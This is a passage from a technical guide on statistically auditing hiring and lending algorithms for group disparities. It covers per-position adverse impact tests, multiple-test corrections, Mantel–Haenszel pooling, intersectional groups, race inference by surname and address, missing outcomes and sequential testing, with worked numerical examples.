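A "share" here is the fraction of a group's applications that go to a given job, and the averages are over the two groups. In the example with shifting applications, the part due to unequal rates is zero, and the part due to where people applied is 0.4 × 0.60 − 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12, which is the whole gap. In the example with opposite gaps, both parts are zero because the gaps in the two jobs cancel out, so the operator has to look at the individual jobs as well as the totals.

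A gap that comes from where people apply can still reflect discrimination. If recruiters steer group B towards the job with fewer openings, comparing people only within jobs hides the effect. At Duke Power, comparing pay within departments would have missed the main disparity, because the company had kept Black employees in the worst-paid department. Separate counts test whether the model treats applicants for the same job alike, while the pooled count can reveal a problem in advertising or referral.

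### Adverse impact in one vendor's positions

US guidelines favour separate counts. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) applies the adverse impact test to the total selection process "for a job". The vendor pymetrics, whose models screen applicants for many employers, had published only pooled figures, which showed no adverse impact. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the vendor's records and counted each position separately.

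The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. To build a model, pymetrics compared the game results of at least 50 current employees in a role with those of people chosen at random from its database. It also tried to remove disparities from each model before use. The models recommended about 58% of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider the rest.

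Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as showing adverse impact against a group only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact | Adverse impact after correction for multiple tests | Share of the group's applications sent to the positions in the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.87% |
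| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.82% |

The pooled ratio for Black applicants is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, well above four-fifths. The paper also reports 0.839, which is an average over positions and compares Black applicants with the most-selected group in each one. Yet about a quarter of Black applicants' applications (39,986) went to positions with adverse impact against them. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward. The corresponding number for Asian applicants is 29,320.

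Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary for a general audience, explains the masking with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. The table suggests that outright cancellation was not the main cause, since only four positions had adverse impact against white applicants. More probably, an average dominated by positions with small gaps hid the large gaps in a minority of positions. The 26% is a share of applications, although the summary describes it as a share of Black applicants, for whom the figure is 30.7%.

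Grouping similar jobs was still too coarse to reveal adverse impact in individual positions. The average ratio for Black applicants across computing and mathematical positions was 0.81, but one in six of those positions showed adverse impact after correction.

Bommasani and colleagues tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, which left out between 49% and 57% of the 1,746 positions, depending on the group. They expect their figures to understate the total, both because of this exclusion and because about 60% of applicants had no race on record. They had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so the study establishes adverse impact but not whether the models were valid or the employers liable.

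The study shows that pooling across jobs can mask disparities, but it can't show drift because it combines all of a position's applications over the four years. A position whose gap existed from the first day could have the same totals as one whose gap opened in the final year.

### Correcting for hundreds of tests

Counting each position separately means running many tests, and some will be significant by chance. If none of the 772 positions had a real gap, a one-sided cutoff of z = 1.96 would still flag about 19 of them, and comparing Black applicants with whichever group did best would raise that number. The 136 positions flagged before correction are far too many to be explained by chance alone, but some of them are probably false positives.

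The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but with 772 tests a gap would need a p-value below 0.000065 to be flagged, so most moderate gaps would be missed.

In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed limiting the expected share of false alarms among flagged results, counting the share as zero when nothing is flagged. With m tests and a tolerated rate q, usually 5%, their procedure works as follows.

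1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th smallest with i × q / m.
3. Find the largest i whose p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Flag that result and every result with a smaller p-value.

Here is the procedure on eight jobs with q at 5%.

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00625 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.01875 | Yes |
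| 4 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.03125 | No |
| 6 | 0.048 | 0.0375 | No |
| 7 | 0.300 | 0.04375 | No |
| 8 | 0.700 | 0.05 | No |

Without correction, six jobs would be significant. Bonferroni would leave one, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure leaves four. The job with the third-lowest p-value misses its threshold but still counts because the job with the fourth-lowest meets its own. If none of the eight jobs had a real gap, an average of 8 × 0.024, or about 0.19, p-values would be 0.024 or less. Four jobs have p-values that low, so false alarms should make up no more than about 5% of them.

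The guarantee is an average over many uses of the procedure, so it doesn't mean each flagged job has a 95% chance of a real gap. Benjamini and Hochberg proved the guarantee for independent tests, but in the pymetrics data, 42 models served positions at more than one company, so some results are likely to be related.

Whether to correct for multiple tests depends on who is running them. A vendor that screens hundreds of positions to find ones for closer review wants few false leads, and Benjamini and Hochberg had this kind of screening in mind as one use of their correction. An employer that checks its only position runs one test and has nothing to correct. The same position can therefore fail the employer's check and pass the vendor's, as could happen with the 54 positions that no longer counted as showing adverse impact against Black applicants after correction. Bommasani and colleagues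 say the uncorrected results may be just as relevant to enforcement, because the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate. Checking the same position every month also multiplies the tests, but that calls for sequential methods.

### Combining small jobs with the Mantel–Haenszel method

Many jobs have too few applicants to test alone. Suppose ten jobs each have 40 applicants from group A and 40 from group B, and each selects 20 from A and 14 from B. Every job has an impact ratio of 0.70 but a z of only about 1.4, so none of the differences is statistically significant, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure flags none of the jobs.

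The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the evidence while still comparing applicants only within the same job. For each job, it calculates how many people from group B the job would have selected if selection had nothing to do with group:

expected = n_B × K / N

where n_B is the number of applicants from group B, K is the number selected from both groups and N is the number of applicants. It then adds up the differences between the observed and expected numbers, and divides by the standard deviation of that sum:

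z = Σ(observed − expected) / √ΣV, with V = n_A × n_B × K × (N − K) / [N² × (N − 1)]

V is the variance of the same count that Fisher's exact test uses. Each of the ten jobs selected three fewer people from group B than expected, 14 instead of 17, and V is 4.95. The total shortfall is 30, its standard deviation is √49.5, or about 7.0, and z is about −4.3. Chance would produce a result that extreme about twice in 100,000 tries. The method also gives a combined odds ratio:

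odds ratio = Σ(B selected × A rejected / N) / Σ(A selected × B rejected / N)

In this example the odds ratio is 0.54.

In the earlier case where group B's applications shifted to the 30% job, the Mantel–Haenszel z is exactly zero because each job selected as many people from group B as expected. The method therefore removes the false disparity that pooling created, but it misses the hidden one. When one job favours group A by 20 points and another favours group B by 20 points, group B's shortfall in the first cancels its surplus in the second, and z is again zero. For this reason, Mitratech recommends checking that the gaps favour the same group before combining them. Job-by-job tests with a correction detect large gaps in a few jobs, and Mantel–Haenszel detects small gaps that recur across many, so a vendor has good reason to run both.

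### Intersectional groups

Intersectional groups are defined by several characteristics at once, such as Black women. Gaps between these groups can cancel when the groups are pooled, just as they do across jobs. If a model selects 60% of white women and of Black men but 40% of white men and of Black women, and the four groups are equal in size, the selection rate is 50% for each race and each sex.

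Finer groups reveal such patterns but leave fewer people in each. In the earlier example, a test needs about 320 applicants per group to detect the difference between selection rates of 50% and 39% four times out of five. If the operator splits both groups in half by sex, each subgroup has 160 applicants, and the chance of detecting the same gap falls to about one in two.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculate the smallest group in which a test can find a disadvantage. This minimum is much larger for a selective employer. If a model rejects 90% of people overall, the smallest such group has 35 members, and the model must reject all 35, which would happen by chance about 2.5% of the time. If the model rejects half of all people, a group of ten can show a disadvantage, but only if the model rejects at least nine of them.

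Ferrara and colleagues use a large-sample test when the group and the people outside it each include at least 30 selected and 30 rejected people, and a Bayesian estimate otherwise. They repeatedly split the COMPAS data at random and compared their tests with a fixed limit of 0.1 on the selection gap. For one small group, the gap exceeded the fixed limit in roughly half of the splits, while their tests gave the same result every time. But their definition treats any statistically significant gap as a violation, so it can flag trivial gaps in very large groups. Their procedure also tests one group at a time, so an operator with dozens of groups would still need to correct for multiple comparisons.

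Using more groups also distorts the impact ratio, which divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. With eight groups of 100 applicants, each with a true selection rate of 50%, the highest observed rate will typically be about 57% and the lowest about 43%, which gives a ratio of 0.75. An audit would usually find a group with a ratio below four-fifths by chance.

In the pymetrics data, Bommasani and colleagues found that 43.84% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, compared with 25.87% for Black applicants as a whole. Yet the models recommended Black women slightly more often than Black men overall, 53.0% against 52.0%. Comparing Black women with the most selected of many smaller groups may explain part of the higher adverse impact figure. If an operator adds categories halfway through a monitoring period, adverse impact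 ratios could fall for the same reason.

### Partial pooling

Operators can estimate a small group's rate using data from other groups as well as its own, instead of merging the group with everyone else or relying on a handful of people. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) tested ways of doing this on samples of 5,000 hospital admissions of people with diabetes, divided into 32 groups by race, age and sex. A typical sample had 2,689 women, of whom 620 were at least 80 years old, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic.

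One of their methods, called empirical Bayes, moves each group's observed rate towards the overall average:

estimate = average + w × (observed rate − average), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here n is the size of the group, σ² is the variance of a single decision and τ² is the variance of the true rates between groups. Suppose the average selection rate is 50%, so σ² is about 0.25, and true rates typically differ from the average by 5 points, so τ² is 0.0025. If a model selects two people from a group of six, the observed rate is 33%, w is 0.06 and the estimate is 49%. If it selects 200 people from a group of 600, the observed rate is the same, but w is 0.86 and the estimate is 36%.

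Herlihy and colleagues prefer a regression that can also use a group's race, age and sex separately, so the estimate for older Hispanic women draws on other older patients, other Hispanic patients and other women. Both methods were much more accurate than separate estimates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The regression's confidence intervals were also up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) takes a similar approach and averages over several models.

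Partial pooling reduces the average error by pulling estimates for unusual groups towards the rest, so if a model really does treat one small group far worse than any other, the estimate will understate the problem. An operator should therefore keep the raw counts next to the adjusted estimates. A small adjusted gap also does not establish equal treatment. Herlihy and colleagues found no significant variation in the share of readmissions the model missed, and concluded that the groups were too small to tell.

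*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) questions the goal of treating all groups equally. Because data on small intersectional groups is so limited, it suggests accounting for uncertainty and asking whether a system treats each group well enough. This avoids comparisons with whichever small group scored best by chance, but someone has to decide what counts as well enough.

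### Pooled data in New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly audit of automated hiring tools, with impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, in the Rules of the City of New York, illustrates the calculation with an example in which a vendor collects data from multiple employers and an auditor combines it in one set of tables. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), confirms that the employers need not have hired for the same type of position. Bommasani and colleagues criticise this pooling because it blurs the distinctions that revealed adverse impact in their own data.

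Some pooling is justified because a new user of a tool has no data, and a small employer may never have enough. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) allows an employer to rely on other employers' data if it has never used the tool or if it gives the auditor its own data too. But this allows even employers that don't need pooled data to use it. In one of the department's examples, an employer has three years of data, enough for a statistically significant audit of its own, and may still rely on an audit that pools data from several employers.

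The rules also let auditors leave out the impact ratio of any category with less than 2% of the data, provided they justify the exclusion and report the category's size and rate. A percentage threshold is a poor guide to reliability. In an audit of a million people, it could exclude a group of 19,000, which is more than enough for a precise estimate. In one of the city's examples, with 168 applicants, a group of four is above the threshold. Those four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men tie with 16 Hispanic men for the highest rate, 75%, so the ratios for all the other intersectional groups depend on how these 20 people scored.

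Pooling can make a severe disparity at one employer almost invisible. Suppose an employer's tool selects 50% of 500 applicants in group A and 30% of 500 in group B, a ratio of 0.60. If the auditor adds 10,000 applicants per group from other employers, all selected at 50%, the published ratio is 0.98. Treating each employer as a separate stratum in the Mantel–Haenszel method wouldn't help much, because z would be only about −1.4, compared with −6.5 for the employer alone. Only a separate row for that employer would show the gap. An auditor may add one because the city's requirements are a minimum, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors report every position separately.

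## Measuring when group membership or outcomes are unknown

An operator needs to know applicants' group membership to test each position separately, and it needs their eventual outcomes to compute error rates. Most operators lack some of both. They can partly infer missing group membership from names and addresses, but missing outcomes are harder to recover.

### When only some people report their group

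Race was missing for 60% of the pymetrics applicants and gender for 52%. Each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask applicants their race, Bommasani and colleagues explain, so the missing race data reflect employers' policies as well as applicants' choices. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of LinkedIn's US members who have reported their race at about 6%. US rules generally bar lenders from asking about race, except for mortgages. Employers could have less reason to ask if federal workforce reports end, as proposed.

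People who answer a survey may differ from those who don't, and LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically. The corrected estimates were in the right direction, but their size was hard to estimate accurately, and each system being tested would have needed its own correction.

A change in who reports their group can look like disparity drift. Suppose a model selects half of the 1,000 applicants in each of groups A and B, and 60% of both selected and rejected applicants report their group. The log then contains 300 selected and 300 rejected applicants from group B, a selection rate of 50%. The employer redesigns its form, and the share of selected group B applicants who report their group falls to 40%. The log now contains 200 selected and 300 rejected applicants from group B, a selection rate of 40%. The impact ratio has fallen from 1.0 to 0.80, although the model still selects half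 of each group.

The operator can detect this because it knows the decision on every applicant, including those who didn't report a group. In the example, applicants who reported a group and those who didn't had the same selection rate at launch, but afterwards the rates were 45% and 56%, respectively. A vendor's pooled figures can also jump when a large employer starts or stops collecting race, so the share of applicants who report a group needs tracking by employer and position.

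### Estimating race from a surname and an address

When nobody has asked people their race, US analysts commonly use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. The CFPB used it in a car loan case against Ally Bank, which settled for $98 million. Here is the calculation for one applicant, with invented numbers and only two groups.

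1. Look up the surname in census tables. Say 30% of people with this name are Black and 70% are white.
2. Look up the area. Say 6 of every 100,000 Black Americans live there, and 1 of every 100,000 white Americans.
3. Multiply the two figures for each group, which gives 0.30 × 6 = 1.8 and 0.70 × 1 = 0.7.
4. Divide each product by their sum. The probability that the applicant is Black is 1.8 / 2.5, or 72%.

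This is Bayes' rule, with the surname as the starting estimate and the address as new evidence:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / sum of the same product over all races

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. Relatives who share a name often live near each other, which breaks that assumption. Broad racial categories break it too. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) notes that among Asian Americans, the surname Gupta is a clue to where someone lives and how much they earn. The census tables also have to describe the people under study, and a company's applicants are not a cross-section of the country. An employer that changes where it advertises can therefore make the probabilities less accurate without changing its software.

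Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a version of Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. Assigning each voter to their most probable group was correct for 81% of voters overall but only 65% of Black voters, 32% of whom were labelled white. *STRATA* (2025), a paper on a rival method, cites research on Florida voters in which BISG often classified members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as white. It puts the overall error rate in that research at 15.1%.

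*ℓBISG* (2026) replaces the census tables of names by race with lists of names typical of each group. It performed as well as standard BISG on voters in Florida and North Carolina.

### How random errors shrink a disparity

Suppose 100 applicants have surnames that make them 80% likely to belong to group B, and another 100 have surnames that make them 80% likely to belong to group A. Each group then has 100 members. The model selects 50% of group A and 40% of group B, whatever their surnames, so it selects 42 of the first 100 applicants and 48 of the second 100. The operator sees only the surnames and the decisions.

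| Method | Group A's rate | Group B's rate | B's rate ÷ A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 50% | 40% | 0.80 |
| Assign everyone to the likelier group | 48% | 42% | 0.875 |
| Count everyone in both groups, weighted by probability | 46.8% | 43.2% | 0.92 |
| Extrapolate from the difference between surnames | 50% | 40% | 0.80 |

Assigning everyone to the likelier group misplaces 20% of each group at random. Group A's apparent rate falls from 50% to 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 40% = 48%, and group B's rises from 40% to 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 50% = 42%. The ratio of the two rates rises from 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule, to 0.875. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, so a test needs nearly three times as many applicants to detect it.

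Labelling errors distort the results more when a group is small. If group B makes up 10% of 1,000 applicants and the same 20% error applies, the people labelled B include 80 actual members and 180 people from group A. The apparent rate is 46.9% for those labelled B and 49.7% for those labelled A, a ratio of 0.94.

Weighting by probability doesn't force anyone into a group, but in this example it shrinks the gap further, to 3.6 points. The probabilities are perfectly accurate, but they don't show which of the people with the same surname were selected. The method therefore assigns both groups the same selection rate within each surname, and more data doesn't correct this. McCartan and colleagues show that weighting understates a disparity whenever one group does worse than the other among people with the same surname, address and other recorded characteristics.

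Extrapolation gives the correct answer here. Moving from surnames that are 20% group B to surnames that are 80% group B lowers the selection rate by 6 points, so moving from 0% to 100% would lower it by 10. McCartan and colleagues built BIRDiE, a fuller model based on this logic. Among North Carolina voters, the true gap between Black and white rates of Democratic registration was 54.6 points. The most popular BISG method estimated the gap at 24.1 points, and BIRDiE estimated it at 48.5.

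The method requires that surnames have no effect on the decision among people with the same race, address and other recorded facts. That is plausible for a model given only test scores, but doubtful for a language model given CVs with names on them, a case where an auditor might want to use the method.

### How other errors exaggerate it

All of this assumes that the errors are random within each group. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows what happens when they aren't, using the example of a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one.

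| | Group A | Group B | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich neighbourhood | 70 | 30 | Everyone |
| Poor neighbourhood | 30 | 70 | Nobody |

The true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who guesses race from the neighbourhood labels everyone in the rich one A and everyone in the poor one B, and reports rates of 100% and 0%. The 30 group B members whom the analyst mislabels are the ones who got loans. Weighting people by their probability of belonging to each group gives the correct 40 points here, because neighbours of different races are approved at the same rate. On real mortgage data, Chen and colleagues found that assigning people to groups generally overstated the gap, and that the size of the error depended heavily on how sure the analyst had to be before assigning someone. Weighting tended to understate the gap.

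This error can also change, which is a worse problem for a monitor. Suppose the lender stops looking at neighbourhoods and approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B in both neighbourhoods. The true gap is still 40 points, but the analyst's estimate drops from 100 points to 16, which looks like a dramatic improvement.

Xin and colleagues found that inferring race overstated the disparity for one group and understated it for another in the same dataset. They matched the North Carolina voters to average car insurance premiums for their postcode, age and gender. By self-reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters. Misclassification alone would have reduced that gap to $1.71, but the estimate from inferred race was $3.42 because the errors were related to local prices. For Asian voters, the estimate was too low, at $1.77 instead of $2.04. Controlling for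 age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment didn't remove the overstatement for Black voters. Premiums in this dataset vary only by postcode, age and gender, so it is close to a worst case for a method that relies on addresses. For a hiring test that ignores addresses, inferred race should exaggerate gaps less and shrink them more.

### Bounds on the true disparity

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, ask what an analyst can establish without assuming anything about the errors. They prove that surnames and addresses can't pin down a disparity, however much data there is, unless they predict either race or the decision perfectly. The data do limit the possibilities. Among N people with the same surname and address, of whom n_B belong to group B and K were selected, the number selected from group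 B must be

at least max(0, n_B + K − N) and at most min(n_B, K)

In the surname example, 80 of the first 100 people belong to group B and 42 were selected, so between 22 and 42 of those selected came from group B. Among the second 100, the range is 0 to 20. Group B's selection rate could therefore be anywhere from 22% to 62%, with group A's falling from 68% to 28% as group B's rises. Surnames that identified the group with 95% certainty would narrow the range considerably, but the gap could still be anywhere from 19 points against group B to 1 point in its favour.

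Kallus and colleagues tried the method on 14,903 US mortgage applications, using county and income to predict race. The ranges contained the true disparities but were wide, and all were compatible with no disparity. Surnames would have narrowed the ranges, but the public data didn't include them. Even ranges this wide show how much of a precise-looking BISG estimate comes from its assumptions, though some people will see them as useless.

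A small set of self-reports can narrow the range much further. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) proves that the true disparity lies between the weighted estimate and the extrapolated one if two conditions hold. Among people with the same estimated probability, members of the group must have higher rates than non-members, and within each group, rates must rise with the estimated probability. The result also holds if both relationships are reversed. The self-reports show whether the conditions hold. On voter data, the range was up to 5.5 times tighter than earlier bounds. This is the most practical option for a company that has surveyed some of its applicants, provided that those who answered don't differ too much from the rest.

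### Matching the data without exposing it

Companies are wary of keeping a table of everyone's estimated race, and LinkedIn's system avoids creating one. One team holds race probabilities, calculated with BISG and adjusted with self-reports. Another holds the model's scores and outcomes. Each team encrypts the member identifiers in its records, and the other team encrypts them again. The order of encryption doesn't affect the result, so each member has the same code on both lists, and the software can match records without revealing whose they are. The second team sends the outcomes in an encrypted form that allows addition and multiplication by known numbers. The first team computes totals weighted by the race probabilities without being able to read the outcomes, and the second team decrypts only the totals.

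The software first randomly changes about 5% of the self-reported answers, so nobody can be sure that a given answer is real. It deletes the individual records after each run. Unlike LinkedIn's system, which works inside one company, related systems built by Airbnb and Meta rely on outside organisations.

Osoba and colleagues report that LinkedIn's tests of two live ranking systems found no statistically significant disparities, but the tests could have missed some. The system uses the weighted estimate, which tends to understate gaps, and encryption doesn't correct this. It also reports a disparity only when the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap. With 95% intervals and two equally precise estimates, this requires a z-statistic of about 2.8 instead of the usual 1.96. The tests also exclude residents of some US states because of local privacy laws. LinkedIn has shown that private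 measurement is feasible at scale, but the same system would be much more informative with more self-reports.

### Outcomes that only selected people produce

Researchers call the lack of outcomes for rejected applicants the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which outcomes, or labels, anyone can see. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites evidence that testing lending models only on approved applicants misrepresents the models' accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

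In the hiring screen a year after launch, the model selects 152 people from group B, of whom 96 do the job well, and rejects 248. This example assumes that the employer hires everyone the model selects. The true positive rate is 96 divided by the number of good candidates in the group, but the employer can't count the good candidates it turned away. If it uses only people with known outcomes, the rate is 96/96, or 100%, as it would be for any model. If it makes no assumption about the 248, it can only place the rate, which is actually 80%, between 28% and 100%.

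The mistake is harder to spot when people can override the model. Suppose a model recommends 80% of good performers in both groups, and recruiters also hire a random 10% of the group A applicants it rejects and 50% of those in group B. Among people with known outcomes, the model had recommended 400 of 410 good performers in group A (98%) and 96 of 108 in group B (89%). The 9-point gap comes entirely from recruiters overriding more of the model's rejections in group B. A change in how often they do this would look like model drift.

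*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that the same problem is called verification bias in medicine. Doctors order a definitive test for only some patients. If they test one group less often and the records count untested patients as healthy, more of the model's correct warnings about that group will look like false alarms.

### Recovering the missing outcomes, and what it costs

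Random acceptance is the most reliable remedy. In the example with overrides, the 10 good performers from group A whom recruiters hired despite the model's rejection count as 100, because each had a one-in-ten chance of being hired. The 12 from group B count as 24, because each had a one-in-two chance. This weighting restores a true positive rate of 80% in both groups.

The weights exist only if every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) states this condition formally, along with a second one. Among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, acceptance must be unrelated to the outcome they would have if accepted. A strict cutoff violates the first condition, since nobody below it is ever accepted. Recruiters who pick promising people on a hunch violate the second.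 A lottery satisfies both because it gives every applicant a chance and picks at random.

But lotteries are expensive. Only 24 of the 248 rejected applicants in group B would do the job well, so about nine in ten of the extra hires would be mistakes. In lending, such mistakes harm the borrower who defaults as well as the bank. The resulting estimate can also be imprecise. If the employer hires 25 of the rejected applicants and two succeed, the data are compatible with a true positive rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Accepting people at random just below the cutoff costs less, because more of them succeed, but it provides no data on good candidates with very low scores. A sensible compromise is to lower the chance of acceptance as the score falls but keep it above zero. The chances can also change over time, and *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2023) provides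 tests that remain valid when they do.

Where accepting cases at random would be unacceptable, as with a dangerous medical procedure, experts can review a random sample of rejected cases without seeing the model's score. This is quick and doesn't require accepting any of them. But it only measures how often the model agrees with the reviewers, who may make the same mistakes. An operator can check the reviewers' accuracy by having them review accepted cases too and comparing their judgments with the actual outcomes.

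*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies another approach, which is to predict the missing outcomes with a second model instead of using only data from accepted people. This costs almost nothing, but the second model is trained on accepted people, so its predictions are least reliable for rejected applicants, whose outcomes are the ones missing.

Bounds require no experiment and no second model. Liu, Molinari and Velez use them to determine whether, whatever the missing outcomes are, a different algorithm would be more accurate for both groups without widening the selection gap. If one exists, the operator has a strong reason to switch. Their paper is a preliminary draft with no real applications yet. Judging by the range of 28% to 100%, bounds on the error rates themselves will often be too wide to trigger an alert.

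### Late outcomes and biased ones

Outcomes take time to appear, even for people who were accepted. Suppose 12% of borrowers in both groups default within a year, with defaults spread evenly over the months. If group A's loans are all a year old and group B's are six months old, the records show default rates of 12% and 6%. A model that gave everyone a 12% risk would seem accurate for group A but seem to greatly overestimate the risk for group B. For the same reason, loans from the latest quarter seem to perform better than earlier ones.

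An operator should compare loans at the same age. If it waits for full-year results, it won't learn how January's decisions turned out until the following January, when it may have already replaced the model. Counting missed payments in the first 90 days is faster, but these may predict default better for one group than for another, so the operator should use older loans to check how well they predict default in each group. The surgical models that Davis and colleagues tracked were unusually easy to monitor because they predicted events within 30 days.

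Some recorded outcomes are people's judgments, such as supervisors' ratings of new hires. Suppose 80% of hires in each group do the job well, but supervisors fail to recognise one in eight of the good performers in group B. The records then show success rates of 80% and 70%. If the model correctly predicted 80% for both groups, an analyst would conclude that it overrates group B, and recalibrating it would cut that group's selection rate because of the supervisors' error. If the model had instead learned from the same supervisors' ratings, its scores would match them and the calibration gap would be zero. An analyst couldn't detect either problem by collecting more ratings of the same kind.

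Sales and error counts help because they are less subjective than supervisors' ratings, but a salesperson's results also depend on which customers the manager assigns. An employer can also have a second person assess samples of work with the names removed. If the gap between groups is much smaller in those assessments than in the supervisors' ratings, the problem is more likely to be in the ratings than in the work.

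### Which statistics remain usable

| What the operator knows | Usable | Not usable without further data or assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Group and outcome for everyone | All the statistics | None, if the outcome is sound |
| Group for everyone, outcomes for selected people | Selection rates, impact and odds ratios, score comparisons, precision, calibration above the cutoff | True and false positive rates, calibration below the cutoff |
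| As above, plus a random sample of rejected people | All the statistics, with wide margins for small groups | Precise error rates for small groups |
| Group for everyone, no outcomes yet | Selection rates, impact and odds ratios, score comparisons | Precision, calibration and error rates |
| Group for some people | The same statistics for people who reported, alongside the reporting share | Claims about everyone, if reporting is related to the decision |
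| Group inferred from names and addresses, some self-reports | A range for the selection gap | A pass or fail close to 0.8, and results for small groups |
| Group inferred from names and addresses only | Bounds, and a rough screen for large gaps | The size of a gap, or a trend in it |
| Neither group nor outcome | Overall selection rate and overall scores | Any disparity |

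## Testing repeatedly without multiplying false alarms

Operators have to decide how often to test their data, because each additional test is another chance for a false alarm. If a hiring model selects two groups at exactly the same underlying rate, and the employer tests each month's new applicants at the 5% level, each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding no difference. The chance that all twelve tests in a year do so is 0.95¹², or 54%. The employer therefore has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and an 84% chance over three years.

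The employer could instead test everyone who has applied since launch, adding the new applicants each month. December's data then includes January's, so the twelve results are similar and the chance of a false alarm rises more slowly, to about 21% after twelve equally spaced looks. It keeps rising with further looks. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, simulated a trial with no real effect and found false alarms in 19.5% of runs after ten looks and 37.6% after 100. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) points out that the chance reaches 100% if the sample size has no limit.

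The two habits also differ in what they detect. A small gap that has existed since launch shows up sooner in the accumulated data. But a 12-point gap that opens after eleven fair months averages out to one point in that data, so a test on the latest month alone is much more likely to find it.

### Corrections and what they cost

The Bonferroni correction applies to repeated monthly tests just as it does to tests across jobs. For twelve tests, the threshold falls from 5% to 0.42%, and the z-statistic has to exceed 2.87 instead of 1.96. With 320 applicants per group each month, one uncorrected test detects the difference between selection rates of 50% and 39% about 80% of the time, while the corrected test detects it 47% of the time. If the gap persists, the employer has an 85% chance of finding it within three months using the corrected test, so the correction often delays detection rather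 than preventing it.

Monitoring has no fixed end, though, and the Bonferroni correction requires the number of tests in advance. One option is to halve the threshold at each test, from 2.5% to 1.25% and so on, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5% however many tests are run. By the twelfth month, the threshold is about 0.001%, and the same gap has only a 6% chance of triggering an alert that month.

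Clinical trials use a better method when the schedule of checks is fixed. A group-sequential design sets a threshold for each planned check, strict at first and looser later, and accounts for the data the checks share. With one check halfway through and one at the end, the thresholds might be p-values of 0.005 and 0.048, for an overall false alarm rate of 5%. An employer that reviews its model in yearly cycles could use such a design. It controls false alarms only for the planned checks, not for an extra one made after a complaint or a news story.

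### Wealth as evidence

Chugg and colleagues use a method called testing by betting, which needs no schedule. Imagine a sceptic who bets against the claim that a model selects two groups at the same rate. She starts with a wealth of 1. In each round she chooses a number λ (lambda), and then sees the decisions on one applicant from group A and one from group B. Write Y₀ for the decision on the applicant from A and Y₁ for the decision on the applicant from B, with 1 for selected and 0 for rejected. Her wealth changes as follows:

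new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(Y₀ − Y₁)]

A positive λ is a bet that the model favours group A, and a negative one is a bet that it favours group B. Here are six rounds with λ fixed at 0.25.

| Round | Group A's applicant | Group B's applicant | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selected | Rejected | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | Selected | Selected | 1 | 1.25 |
| 3 | Rejected | Selected | 0.75 | 0.94 |
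| 4 | Selected | Rejected | 1.25 | 1.17 |
| 5 | Selected | Rejected | 1.25 | 1.46 |
| 6 | Rejected | Rejected | 1 | 1.46 |

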